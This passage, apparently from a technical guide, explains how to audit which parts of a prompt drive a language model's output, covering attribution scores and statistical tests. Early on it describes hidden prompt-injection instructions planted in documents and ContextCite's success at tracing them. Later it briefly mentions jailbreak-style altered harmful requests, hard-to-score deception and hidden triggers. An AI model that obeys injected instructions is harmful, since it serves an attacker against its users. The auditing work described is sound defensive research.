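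Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, later measured an LDS of 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite on the same three collections with Llama 3 8B. They point out that LDS tends to favour methods like ContextCite, which fit their weights to random deletions, because LDS tests predictions of random deletions. A high LDS is good evidence only that the weights predict how deletions change the text's probability.

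ContextCite also did well at finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. It ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. One miss was an instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The instruction changed only a small part of the answer, and most of the rest depended on the genuine article. In another miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire instead of the attacker's text. The model refused even without the attack, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

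### Averaging over replacements

Instead of deleting text, an investigator can average over several replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities to choose the replacements and their weights. Their score applies to one token of the prompt at a time:

A = log [ p(y | x) / Σₜ B(t) p(y | x with t in that position) ].

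The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. B(t) is the probability that t would stand in that position, given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only forwards, so it doesn't supply B(t) directly, but Bayes' rule gives it from two quantities that the model does supply:

B(t) = p(t | text before) × p(text after | text before, t) / (the same product summed over all tokens).

Take the sentence "The kettle arrived broken, and I want my money back", and suppose for simplicity that only three words could fill the place of "broken":

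| Word | Probability from the text before | Probability of the text after | B | Probability of the recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broken | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| late | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| intact | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average probability of approval is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.40, so A = ln(0.5/0.40) = 0.22. Replacing "broken" with "intact" would have given ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. The probabilistic score is much lower because the average includes the original word, which has most of the weight.

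A can therefore never exceed −log B of the original token. If the rest of the prompt made "broken" 98 percent certain, its score could be at most 0.02, even if changing the word would reverse the decision. The score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt. In their newer models, Shilpika and colleagues found that most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt.

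A negative score means the recorded response would be more likely with a typical replacement than with the original token. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct received a passage about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and a question about its launch date. Its answer began with the correct year and then drifted into a comment on grammar. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the ending of "Sentence" scored higher. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

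The experiments covered seven prompts and eight models, none above two billion parameters. On four measures of faithfulness, the score usually did better than five other methods or came close to them. Seven prompts are too few to establish a general ranking of the methods, and the computation required makes larger tests difficult. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 50-token prompt, the full sum takes five million evaluations. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most likely replacements, but leave this for future work.

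### Reducing the cost

Leave-one-out scoring of 20 sentences takes little enough computation to do exactly. For larger jobs, such as attributing thousands of answers to long documents, *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts. One is to cache the calculations for the text before the deleted sentence. This should halve the work in theory, and it made the scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice.

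Another shortcut is to delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The two had a correlation of 0.97 on one question-answering dataset. Scoring the answer with a smaller model of the same family reduces computation the most. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and the correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

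Together the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, and the resulting scores matched the exact leave-one-out results more closely than those of earlier methods. But a small model's scores measure only how the small model responds to the prompt. An auditor who has to explain the large model's output should use the small model only to shortlist sentences, then score those with the large model, an option Liu and colleagues also describe.

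*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses random deletions on a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each of the model's attention heads, the components that produce attention weights. The method can then attribute a new answer from its attention weights, with no further deletions. The paper reports results comparable to those of methods that make deletions for every answer.

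*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of evaluations doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. The algorithm gives each part of the prompt a weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked). A Taylor series around the full prompt approximates the log probability of the recorded text as a function of these weights. One backward pass through the model gives the slope for every part at once. The curvature terms are too numerous to compute, so the algorithm changes all the weights together in random directions and estimates each part's share from how the slopes change.

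The proof assumes stability, meaning that the later terms of the series shrink quickly. Under this assumption, the number of evaluations needed for an error of size ε is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however many parts the prompt has. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations.

There is little evidence from real models so far. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt of 12 short news items on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One item contained the answer, so they evaluated it exactly and used the algorithm for the other 11. The terms of the series shrank over the four orders they measured. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that testing all 12 items directly might have been faster. Their method also masks the model's attention to a part instead of deleting the text, so it measures something slightly different from a deletion test.

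### Facts the model already knows

Suppose the refund document says that Paris is the capital of France, and the assistant repeats this in its letter. Deleting the sentence from the document will hardly change the letter's probability, because the model learned the fact in training. The sentence therefore gets the same low score as an irrelevant one would.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much this matters by controlling part of the model's training. They paired each of a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with a document made from six passages. Three passages came from texts they had used to further train one copy of the model, and three came from texts they had left out of that training. They then used ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods to compare the scores from this copy with those from the original model.

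The extra training changed the rankings a great deal. Agreement between the rankings before and after it was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. The three methods that use the response's log probability also tended to give lower scores after the training. When the researchers used the scores to guess whether a passage came from the training texts, the best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

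Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model can produce the facts without being given them. This is fair if attribution is supposed to credit every passage that supports the answer. But a deletion test measures how much less likely the text would have been without the passage, and if the model can produce the fact anyway, a small drop is the correct result. The guessing test is also demanding, because the methods weren't designed to identify where a passage came from, and the researchers had to add rules to turn scores into labels.

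An investigator can partly resolve the ambiguity by scoring the answer with the whole document removed. If the answer's probability barely falls, the model could have written it without the document, and low scores for individual sentences don't show that they were irrelevant. If the probability falls sharply even though every sentence has a low score, the answer depended on something in the document that deleting one sentence at a time missed.

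### Redundant sentences

That second pattern usually comes from repetition. If the refund document states S twice, leave-one-out scoring gives each copy a score of zero, even though deleting both lowers the log probability of approval by 0.51.

ContextCite does better here because its random versions sometimes lack both copies. Removing one copy lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.85 if the other is already gone, which happens half the time, and otherwise changes nothing. Before the LASSO penalty, each copy therefore gets a weight of about 0.42. The weight halves with every additional copy, so with five copies it is about 0.05, which the penalty may reduce to zero. In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information, though they don't test this. They recommend holding back a few random versions and computing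 LDS on them before trusting the scores.

Experiments by Trinh and colleagues suggest that redundancy is common when several passages deal with one question. With Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first alone recovered 57 percent of the accuracy the model gained from the whole document. Removing it from the document lost only 7 percent of the gain, presumably because the other passages contained much of the same information.

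Two tests are worth running: one that removes a sentence, and one that keeps the sentence but removes everything else that might duplicate it. Deleting whole paragraphs, as AttriBoT does in its first stage, also catches copies that are close together. If the copies are far apart, the investigator has to read the document to find them and then delete them as a group.

### One text and its many equivalents

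A score applies to one exact string, so a sentence that affects only the wording can outrank S, as the one with the customer's name did. Small changes can also add up over a long text. Suppose deleting a sentence about the shop's house style lowers the log-probability of each token in a 200-token letter by 0.02 nats on average. The total drop is 4 nats, which makes the letter about 55 (e⁴) times less likely. Yet the assistant may still approve just as many refunds and tell customers the same things in other words.

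Dividing by the length doesn't help, because the ratio between the two scores is still about eight to one. The house-style sentence scores 0.02 per token, and S, if it affects only the decision, scores 0.51/200 = 0.0026. Token-by-token scores are more informative, since a large change at "approved" is a better sign of an effect on the decision than small changes everywhere. But even a large change at one word may only mean that the model now prefers "granted".

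A deletion can also score zero when it has a large effect on the other possible answers. Suppose it leaves the probability of approval at 0.5 but lowers refusal from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises escalation from 0.2 to 0.4. If the recorded answer was an approval, the deletion scores zero, although it moves one customer in five from refusal to escalation.

Trinh and colleagues compared methods by the accuracy of the model's answers as well as by the probability of a text. TracLLM came first in seven of nine comparisons of accuracy before any extra training, but ContextCite scored higher than TracLLM on LDS every time. The two sets of results come from different questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to be cautious about using LDS to choose a method for explaining decisions.

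### Texts that the sampler could not have produced

Scoring normally uses the model's raw probabilities, at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, but a deployed assistant may sample differently. At temperature 0.5, deleting S lowers the probability of approval from 0.66 to 0.24, which gives a score of 1.02, double the 0.51 at temperature 1. A simple correction is to divide the logits by the assistant's temperature before scoring.

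Top-p and top-k sampling cause a harder problem because they set the probability of some tokens to zero. Suppose the shop had set top-p to 0.45. With S, "approve" alone has a probability of 0.5, so the sampler can pick only that token. Without S, the sampler can pick only "refuse". Deleting S would therefore change the decision every time, and the log probability of the recorded approval would fall to minus infinity, but the raw score would still be 0.51.

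Such a low top-p is unusual, but the same problem occurs with long texts at ordinary settings, because a single excluded token makes the whole text impossible. If each token of a 300-token answer has a 1 percent chance of being excluded after a deletion, the answer remains possible only 5 percent of the time. Scoring with the true decoding probabilities would then give nearly every sentence an infinite score, and the investigator could no longer rank them.

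Raw probabilities avoid this, and Shilpika and colleagues use top-p only to generate the response that they then score. Raw scores describe the underlying model rather than the assistant as deployed. An investigator who uses them for a system with truncated sampling should say so and report which recorded tokens the sampler would have excluded after each deletion. If one of those tokens states the decision, the raw score probably understates the deletion's effect.

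### When to score and when to draw new outputs

Scoring the recorded output is enough when the question is about its exact wording, such as how a customer's name or a phrase from a confidential file got into a letter, because a paraphrase wouldn't count as the same event.

Scoring is also enough when the investigator can list every form the outcome could take. If the assistant has to begin its reply with "approve", "refuse" or "escalate", scoring these three words with and without S gives the probability of each decision under both prompts. These two passes measure the effect of S on the decision exactly, apart from numerical noise, so sampling could not give a more accurate result. The same applies to the letters of a multiple-choice question, as long as the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

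For most other outcomes, the assistant has to write new answers. A free-form letter, for example, can approve a refund in too many ways to score them all. New answers are also necessary when truncated sampling has a large effect, or when the provider doesn't reveal the probability of user-supplied text.

Scoring can save work by suggesting which sentences to test first. The investigator might score all 20 sentences in a prompt, then generate new answers with each of the five highest-scoring sentences removed. The shortlist should also include any group of sentences that repeat one another and a few low-scoring sentences chosen at random, because a sentence can change the decision without changing the probability of the recorded text.

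## Resampling outputs and choosing how many to draw

When scoring isn't possible or isn't enough, the investigator has to estimate a decision's probability by resampling, which means generating many new outputs under each condition and comparing how often the decision occurs.

The investigator runs the refund assistant 90 times on the full document and 90 times on the document without S, in random order. A labeller who can't see which document produced an answer sorts the answers into "approve", "refuse" and "escalate". The 90 answers from the full document don't include the recorded approval. The investigator chose to study that run because it ended in approval, so counting it would bias the approval rate upwards.

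Suppose the assistant approves 47 times with S and 28 times without it, or 52 and 31 percent of the time. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the investigator starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that S has no effect. Under this assumption all 180 runs have the same probability of approval, which is about 75/180, or 0.417. The difference between two samples of 90 would then have a standard error of

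√(0.417 × 0.583 × 2/90) = 0.073.

The observed difference of 0.211 is 2.87 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 0.4 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.004). The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from 7 to 35 percentage points, so 90 draws are enough to show that S matters but give only a rough estimate of how much.

### How many draws a test needs

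The right number of draws depends on the power the investigator wants, which is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the usual formula for one group of observations. The number needed is (z₁ + z₂)² times the variance of one observation, divided by the square of the effect. For a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the square of their sum is 7.85. An ablation has two conditions, and their variances add:

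n = 7.85 [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here n is the number of draws per condition, and p and q are the probabilities of the outcome with and without the sentence.

| Fall in the probability of approval | Draws per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 385 |
| 0.5 to 0.45 | 1,560 |
| 0.1 to 0.05 | 430 |

Halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of draws needed. The investigator doesn't know p and q in advance, so they have to calculate the number of draws from the smallest effect worth reporting and a guess at the baseline. A small pilot can provide the guess. A baseline near 0.5 requires the most draws.

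Many published tests use fewer draws than this. *The Invisible Lottery* (2026) studies how incidental cues in a prompt, such as a persona, change the algorithm a model chooses when it writes code. Its main experiment used 35 draws per condition, which gives 24.7 percent power to detect a 15-point shift from a baseline of 0.5. The formula above gives about 167 draws per condition for a shift of that size. The paper therefore recommends caution about null results near 15 points, but its main findings are repeated shifts of 40 to 90 points, which are easy to detect with 35 draws.

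Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 35 draws per condition, the standard error for a shift from 0.5 to 0.35 is about 12 percentage points, so only an observed difference of 23 points or more is significant. If the true effect is 15 points, every significant result overstates it by at least half.

Some questions need draws from only one condition. A manager might ask whether the assistant approves fewer than 10 percent of refunds once S is gone, regardless of how many it approved before. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for comparing a rate with a threshold. If the assistant approves none of 29 refunds without S, the manager can claim at the 5 percent level that the approval probability is below 10 percent, because a probability of 10 percent or more would produce no approvals in 29 draws less than 5 percent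 of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047).

The number of draws needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold. Cheon and colleagues asked whether language models comply less than 40 percent of the time with harmful requests that have been misspelled, translated or otherwise altered. To get 95 percent power, they calculated sample sizes from each model's compliance rate on the original requests. A model with a rate of 22.7 percent needed 79 samples, one with 27.7 percent needed 159, and the weaker models, with rates close to 40 percent, needed more than 2,000.

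### Testing all 20 sentences

At a 5 percent significance level, about one in 20 tests of irrelevant sentences gives a false alarm. If 19 of the 20 sentences in the refund document are irrelevant, about one of them will look significant on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each sentence needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the set to at most 5 percent. The p-value of 0.004 for S would be significant if S were the only sentence tested, but it would not meet this threshold. The stricter threshold also raises the factor in the formula from 7.85 to 14.9, so detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 takes about 172 draws per condition instead of 90.

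With a separate baseline for each sentence, the 20 tests would take 40 × 172 = 6,880 draws. All the tests can share one set of runs on the full document, which reduces the total to 21 × 172, or about 3,600. But if the shared baseline is 5 points too high, all 20 effects will be 5 points too large. The Bonferroni correction is still valid because it doesn't require independent tests.

Every comparison uses the baseline, so it makes sense to measure it more precisely than the rest. Drawing 476 outputs for the full document and 98 for each shortened one gives each test the same power as before and reduces the total to about 2,440 draws.

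Scoring the recorded text first can save more draws. If it reduces the list to five sentences, the threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and six conditions with 134 draws each take about 800 draws. Choosing the five sentences from the same draws that later test them would bias the test, because it would favor sentences that stood out in those draws by chance.

Two other corrections are less strict. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05/19 to the next, 0.05/18 to the third, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Cheon and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sentences. It is better suited to a search for leads than to a report that names one sentence as the cause, because one wrong lead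 in 20 does little harm in a search. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends writing down the set of tests and the correction before collecting data, since it is easy to add prompts, settings and labelling rules until something becomes significant.

### Comparing meanings

Counting works when outcomes fall into a short list of categories. There may be no such list if the investigator wants to know whether deleting a sentence changes the assistant's advice in any way. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose distribution-based perturbation analysis for this case in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*.

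The method draws k outputs from the original prompt and k from the changed one. A separate embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists measures how close the two texts are in meaning.

Next, the investigator collects two sets of similarities. P₀ contains the similarities between the original prompt's outputs, which show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. P₁ contains the similarities between each output from the original prompt and each output from the changed prompt. If the change has no effect, the two sets should have similar distributions. The effect size, ω, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these distributions, which is zero when they are identical and has a fixed maximum.

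The p-value comes from a permutation test. If the change has no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt produced which output, so the investigator can shuffle the 2k outputs, split them into two new groups and compute ω again. After B shuffles,

p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with ω at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B).

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), so a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 needs at least 399 shuffles. The shuffles reuse the outputs already drawn, so they require no further calls to the model.

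Shuffling the outputs rather than the similarities matters because the similarities are far from independent. With 90 outputs per prompt, P₀ contains 4,005 similarities, all of which come from the same 90 texts. An earlier version of the method, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), assumed that the similarities could be exchanged. The 2025 version drops this assumption.

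In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues gave nine models a healthcare question and added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles, including a comedian and a child, to change them. With GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, but only two of the other four did, compared with three for GPT-3.5.

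Rauba and colleagues conclude that the large models behaved as expected and the small ones did not, but one of their small models, Llama 3.1 8B, matched their expectations as well as GPT-3.5 did. The conclusion does hold for Gemma-2-9B, another small model, where three medical roles had a significant effect and none of the others did.

The values of ω are hard to interpret on their own. Two finite samples from the same distribution are almost never identical, so ω is above zero even when the distribution hasn't changed. For GPT-4, ω was between 0.20 and 0.25 for the medical roles, which was not significant, and 0.32 for the comedian. An investigator should therefore report the observed ω together with the values from the shuffles.

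### A blind spot in the comparison

Comparing P₀ with P₁ can miss large effects. Suppose the similarity of two answers is 1 if they reach the same decision and 0 otherwise. Two answers to the full refund document match with probability 0.38, and an answer to the full document matches an answer to the document without S with probability 0.34. Removing S changes the approval rate by 20 percentage points but the match probability by only 4, so detecting the effect from matches takes many more draws.

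The effect can even disappear. Suppose an assistant approves half of refund requests and refuses the rest, but refuses all of them after a deletion. Two answers to the full document match half the time, and an answer to the full document also matches an answer to the shortened one half the time. P₀ and P₁ are therefore identical, even though approvals have fallen from 50 percent to zero. With embeddings, P₀ and P₁ are unlikely to be exactly identical, but the test would also have little power if they were nearly so.

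The solution is to include the similarities among the changed prompt's outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance that does this, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity within the first group + average similarity within the second group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

The distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the assistant that stops approving refunds, and 0.38 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.08 for the deletion of S. With this measure of similarity, the distance is zero only if every decision has the same probability under both prompts. The energy distance works the same way but uses distances instead of similarities. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) combines it with a permutation test to measure how much each token in a prompt matters.

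Gao and colleagues designed their test to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. They measured the similarity of two texts by counting the positions at which both have the same token. With an average of 10 draws per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against changes such as lower numerical precision and watermarking. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. The test pooled 25 prompts, so each comparison used 250 draws from each source, and the results don't show that 10 draws are enough for a single refund document.

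The similarity measure also determines which differences the test can detect. Counting matching tokens would flag a sentence in the prompt that affects only the assistant's house style, while comparing decisions would ignore it. Requiring whole texts to match exactly would detect any difference given enough draws, but in a small sample of long answers no two texts will match, so the test can't detect a difference. If the question is about a decision, counting decisions is simpler than any of these methods and usually has more power.

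### Harmless rewording changes the answers too

Rauba and colleagues repeated their experiment with three other embedding models, and all eight roles, including the medical ones, had a significant effect with each model. The energy distance gave the same result. The medical roles probably did change the answers slightly, but the main experiment failed to detect the change.

With enough draws, almost any change to a prompt has a statistically significant effect. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" It answered "yes" 87.0 percent of the time, and 94.8 percent when they wrote "R.A. Fisher" instead. They used 168,700 draws per version, but by the formula above, about 210 per version would usually have been enough to detect the difference. Paraphrasing can also affect accuracy, which fell by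 6 to 10 percentage points for two seven-billion-parameter models in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025).

A significant result for a sentence S shows that deleting S changed the output distribution, but any small edit might have changed it as much. If moving a comma changes the approval rate by 8 points and deleting S also changes it by 8 points, the content of S hasn't had much influence.

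*Compared to What?* (2026) requires the edit of interest to have a larger effect than a paraphrase of the original prompt. A language model writes the paraphrase, changing about the same fraction of tokens as the edit does. A second baseline adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the prompt. For the refund document, an investigator could also delete neutral sentences about as long as S.

Acharyya and colleagues build the rewordings into the test itself. Their null hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers a range of probabilities instead of one. It holds if the changed prompt's probability of a "yes" lies within the range produced by harmless rewordings of the original. The test has four steps:

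1. Choose m harmless rewordings of the original prompt.
2. Draw r answers to each rewording and r to the changed prompt, and compute the rate of "yes" for each.
3. Find the rewording whose rate is closest to the changed prompt's rate, and call the gap T.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if T is larger than a threshold ε.

The threshold ε and the number of rewordings m depend on each other. Suppose harmless rewordings of the refund document give approval rates spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and the investigator knows each rate exactly. For a document with a rate in this range, the probability that all m rewordings are more than ε away is at most (1 − ε/0.10)ᵐ. With ε = 0.03, nine rewordings bring this below 5 percent, since 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04. The document without S has a rate of 0.3, which is at least 0.15 from any rewording, so the test rejects it. If deleting the opening hours gave a rate of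 0.49, that document would usually pass.

In practice the investigator has to estimate the rates, which adds 2m/√r to the guaranteed bound on the false alarm rate, where m is the number of rewordings and r is the number of draws per prompt. With nine rewordings, this term alone stays above 5 percent until r reaches about 130,000, or more than a million draws in total. The bound is a worst case, and in simulations the actual false alarm rate was often much lower.

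Acharyya and colleagues tried the test on 72 versions of the question about Fisher, which varied his title, the form of his name and details such as "statistician" or "biostatistician". The test greatly reduced the rejections caused by the two full stops. It still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with a large sampling budget, a change to "geneticist". Generating the yes-or-no answers with a small model took about 100 hours on one GPU and cost about $200, which is affordable. Long letters from a commercial model would be too expensive to test this way.

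The composite test also depends on the investigator's judgment of which rewordings are harmless, and including one unusual version with an approval rate of 0.31 would hide the effect of S completely. The calculation assumes that the rates are evenly spread, although Acharyya and colleagues found that theirs weren't. The results also apply only to the kinds of rewording included in the set. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which compares answers to 262 prompts with answers to paraphrases of them, explicitly limits its conclusion to the paraphrases tested.

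Using a fixed tolerance takes less computation. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, set theirs by measuring how far an acceptable change, such as a different prompting style, moves the scores. If harmless edits to the refund document move approvals by up to 5 points, the investigator can test whether the effect of S exceeds 5 points instead of zero. The denominator of the formula becomes (0.20 − 0.05)², which raises the number of draws from 90 to about 160 per condition.

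### What temperature does to the test

Temperature changes both the size of an effect and the noise around it. Suppose an assistant can only approve or refuse, and the approval logit is 0.2 higher than the refusal logit. Deleting one sentence changes this gap to −0.2. In a second case, a deletion reduces the gap from 3 to 1.

| Temperature | Approval rate, gap 0.2 to −0.2 | Draws per condition | Approval rate, gap 3 to 1 | Draws per condition |
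|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 to 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.40 | 97 | 0.998 to 0.88 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.45 | 390 | 0.95 to 0.73 | 39 |
| 2 | 0.52 to 0.48 | 1,570 | 0.82 to 0.62 | 79 |

Although the formula is only approximate for rates as close to 1 as 0.998, the two cases show that greedy decoding can exaggerate an effect or hide it. In the first case, it turns a 10-point effect into a complete reversal. In the second, the effect at temperature 1 is more than twice as large, but greedy decoding shows no effect because approval remains the more likely answer. Gao and colleagues make the same criticism of audits that use greedy decoding, which compare only the most likely token at each step.

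The test should use the deployed system's decoding settings, even if another temperature would require fewer draws. Detecting the effect of deleting S from the refund document takes about 90 draws per condition at temperature 1 and only 18 at temperature 0.5, where the deletion lowers the approval rate from 0.66 to 0.24. But customers of an assistant running at temperature 1 will not experience that 42-point drop. If a test uses a temperature other than the deployed one, the report should say that it does not measure the effect in the deployed system.

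### Mistakes in labelling

Resampling produces hundreds of answers that need to be labelled, often by another language model. If the labeller is 90 percent accurate, as in the earlier example, the measured rates are 0.50 and 0.34. This shrinks the effect of S to 16 points, so the formula gives about 145 draws per condition instead of 90.

Drawing more outputs restores the statistical power, but the measured effect is still too small. To correct it, the investigator can check a random sample of labels by hand, estimate the two accuracy rates and divide the measured effect by their sum minus one, which here gives 0.16/0.8 = 0.20. The sample should include answers from both conditions, because the labeller may be less accurate on one of them. For example, letters written without S may be vaguer about the decision and so harder to label, in which case a single correction would be wrong.

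Richter and colleagues found that their test tolerates some noise in the scores. They warn, however, that behaviours such as deception may be difficult to score reliably from a prompt and its answer alone.

### Many draws from a few documents

If the question is about one document, repeated draws from that document are independent observations, and the formula applies unchanged. But if a shop wants to know how much reports of damage affect refunds in general, the documents are a sample too, and drawing more answers from each one doesn't make up for having only a few documents.

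Suppose the effect varies from document to document with a standard deviation of 15 points. With m documents and r draws per condition from each,

variance of the average effect = 0.15²/m + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(m × r).

Taking 200 draws per condition from each of ten documents gives a standard error of about 5 points. An investigator who treats the 2,000 draws per condition as independent observations from one source will calculate 1.5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty. Spreading the same number of draws over 100 documents, with 20 per condition from each, reduces the true standard error to about 2 points. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends planning the sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompts.

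The analysis has to reflect this structure. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* draws four answers per paraphrased prompt and calculates its confidence intervals by families of related prompts. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each question its own starting level, to account for questions that produce longer answers whatever the condition. But this regression assumes that the condition has the same effect on every question. If the effects vary, its standard errors will be too small, and the regression should also let the condition's effect differ by question.

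### Stopping as soon as the result is significant

An investigator who pays for every draw will want to check the results as they come in and stop when the p-value falls below 0.05. Each check is another opportunity for a significant result to arise by chance, so ten equally spaced checks raise the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of draws in advance. Another is to use a test that stays valid however often the investigator checks the results. Richter and colleagues use one based on betting. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The investigator can therefore stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and reject the null hypothesis at the 5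 percent level.

For the refund assistant, each round could use two answers, the first to the full document and the second to the document without S. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the first answer is an approval, multiplied by 0.6 if only the second is, and unchanged otherwise. When S has no effect, a lone approval is equally likely to be the first answer or the second, so the bettor gains nothing on average. With the real effect of S, only the first is an approval with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and only the second with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The wealth then takes roughly 75 rounds on average to reach 20. These multipliers are the best possible for this effect, and an investigator who has to guess them will usually need more rounds.

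Richter and colleagues instead train a small neural network on the earlier batches to choose the bets. They tested this method by using a toxicity score to compare language models with copies they had trained to be less safe. With 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80 percent of the time. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it gave a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time. The test isn't designed to find rare and isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

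Betting tests are also useful for monitoring a service over months, when there is no natural point to stop sampling. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares each new set of answers with an original set and combines the resulting p-values in a similar way, so that repeated checks don't make a false alarm more likely.

### When the test finds nothing

Suppose the investigator deletes the shop's opening hours, and the assistant approves 45 of 90 refunds before and 42 of 90 after. The difference is far from significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −11 to 18 points, so the opening hours could still have an effect almost as large as that of S.

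A high p-value means only that a test found no evidence of a difference, not that the two things compared are the same. *LANTERN* (2026) compares the word frequencies of exam questions before and after alterations, and concludes from a p-value of 0.975 that both sets follow the same distribution. Without the test's power, a reader can't tell how large a difference it might have missed.

Rauba and colleagues' experiment with longer prompts has the same ambiguity. None of the eight roles had a significant effect when the prompt was 800 or 900 tokens long, though several did in shorter prompts. The role instruction may matter less in a long prompt, or the answers may vary too much for its effect to be detectable with the same number of draws. Rauba and colleagues describe the changes as harder to detect, which is consistent with both explanations.

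To show that a sentence has little effect, the investigator has to choose a margin and collect enough draws for the confidence interval to fit inside it. Even if the opening hours have no effect, the investigator needs about 1,700 draws per condition for an 80 percent chance of showing, at the 5 percent level, that the hours change the approval rate by less than 5 points. With 90 draws, the investigator can report only that an effect of more than about 18 points is unlikely.

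## When the cause works through text the model wrote itself

Drawing new outputs after a deletion measures everything the deletion changes, including the text the model writes before its answer. Many current models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. A sentence in the prompt can affect the answer directly or by changing this reasoning.

Suppose the refund assistant now reasons before it answers, and its reasoning either favours the customer or doesn't:

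| Reasoning | Probability with S | Probability without S | Approval with S | Approval without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the customer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The overall approval rates are still 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.5 with S and 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.3 without it, so the total effect of S is still 20 percentage points. But if an investigator deletes S and leaves the recorded reasoning in place, approval falls by only the direct effect of 5 points, from 0.80 to 0.75 or from 0.20 to 0.15. The other 15 points come from the change S makes to the reasoning. If S stayed in the prompt but the assistant reasoned as it does without S, it would approve with probability 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35 instead of 0.5.

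The two parts add up to the total here because S is worth 5 points whatever the reasoning. They don't add up if S has a larger effect after some kinds of reasoning than after others, so it is safer to measure the total than to calculate it from the parts.

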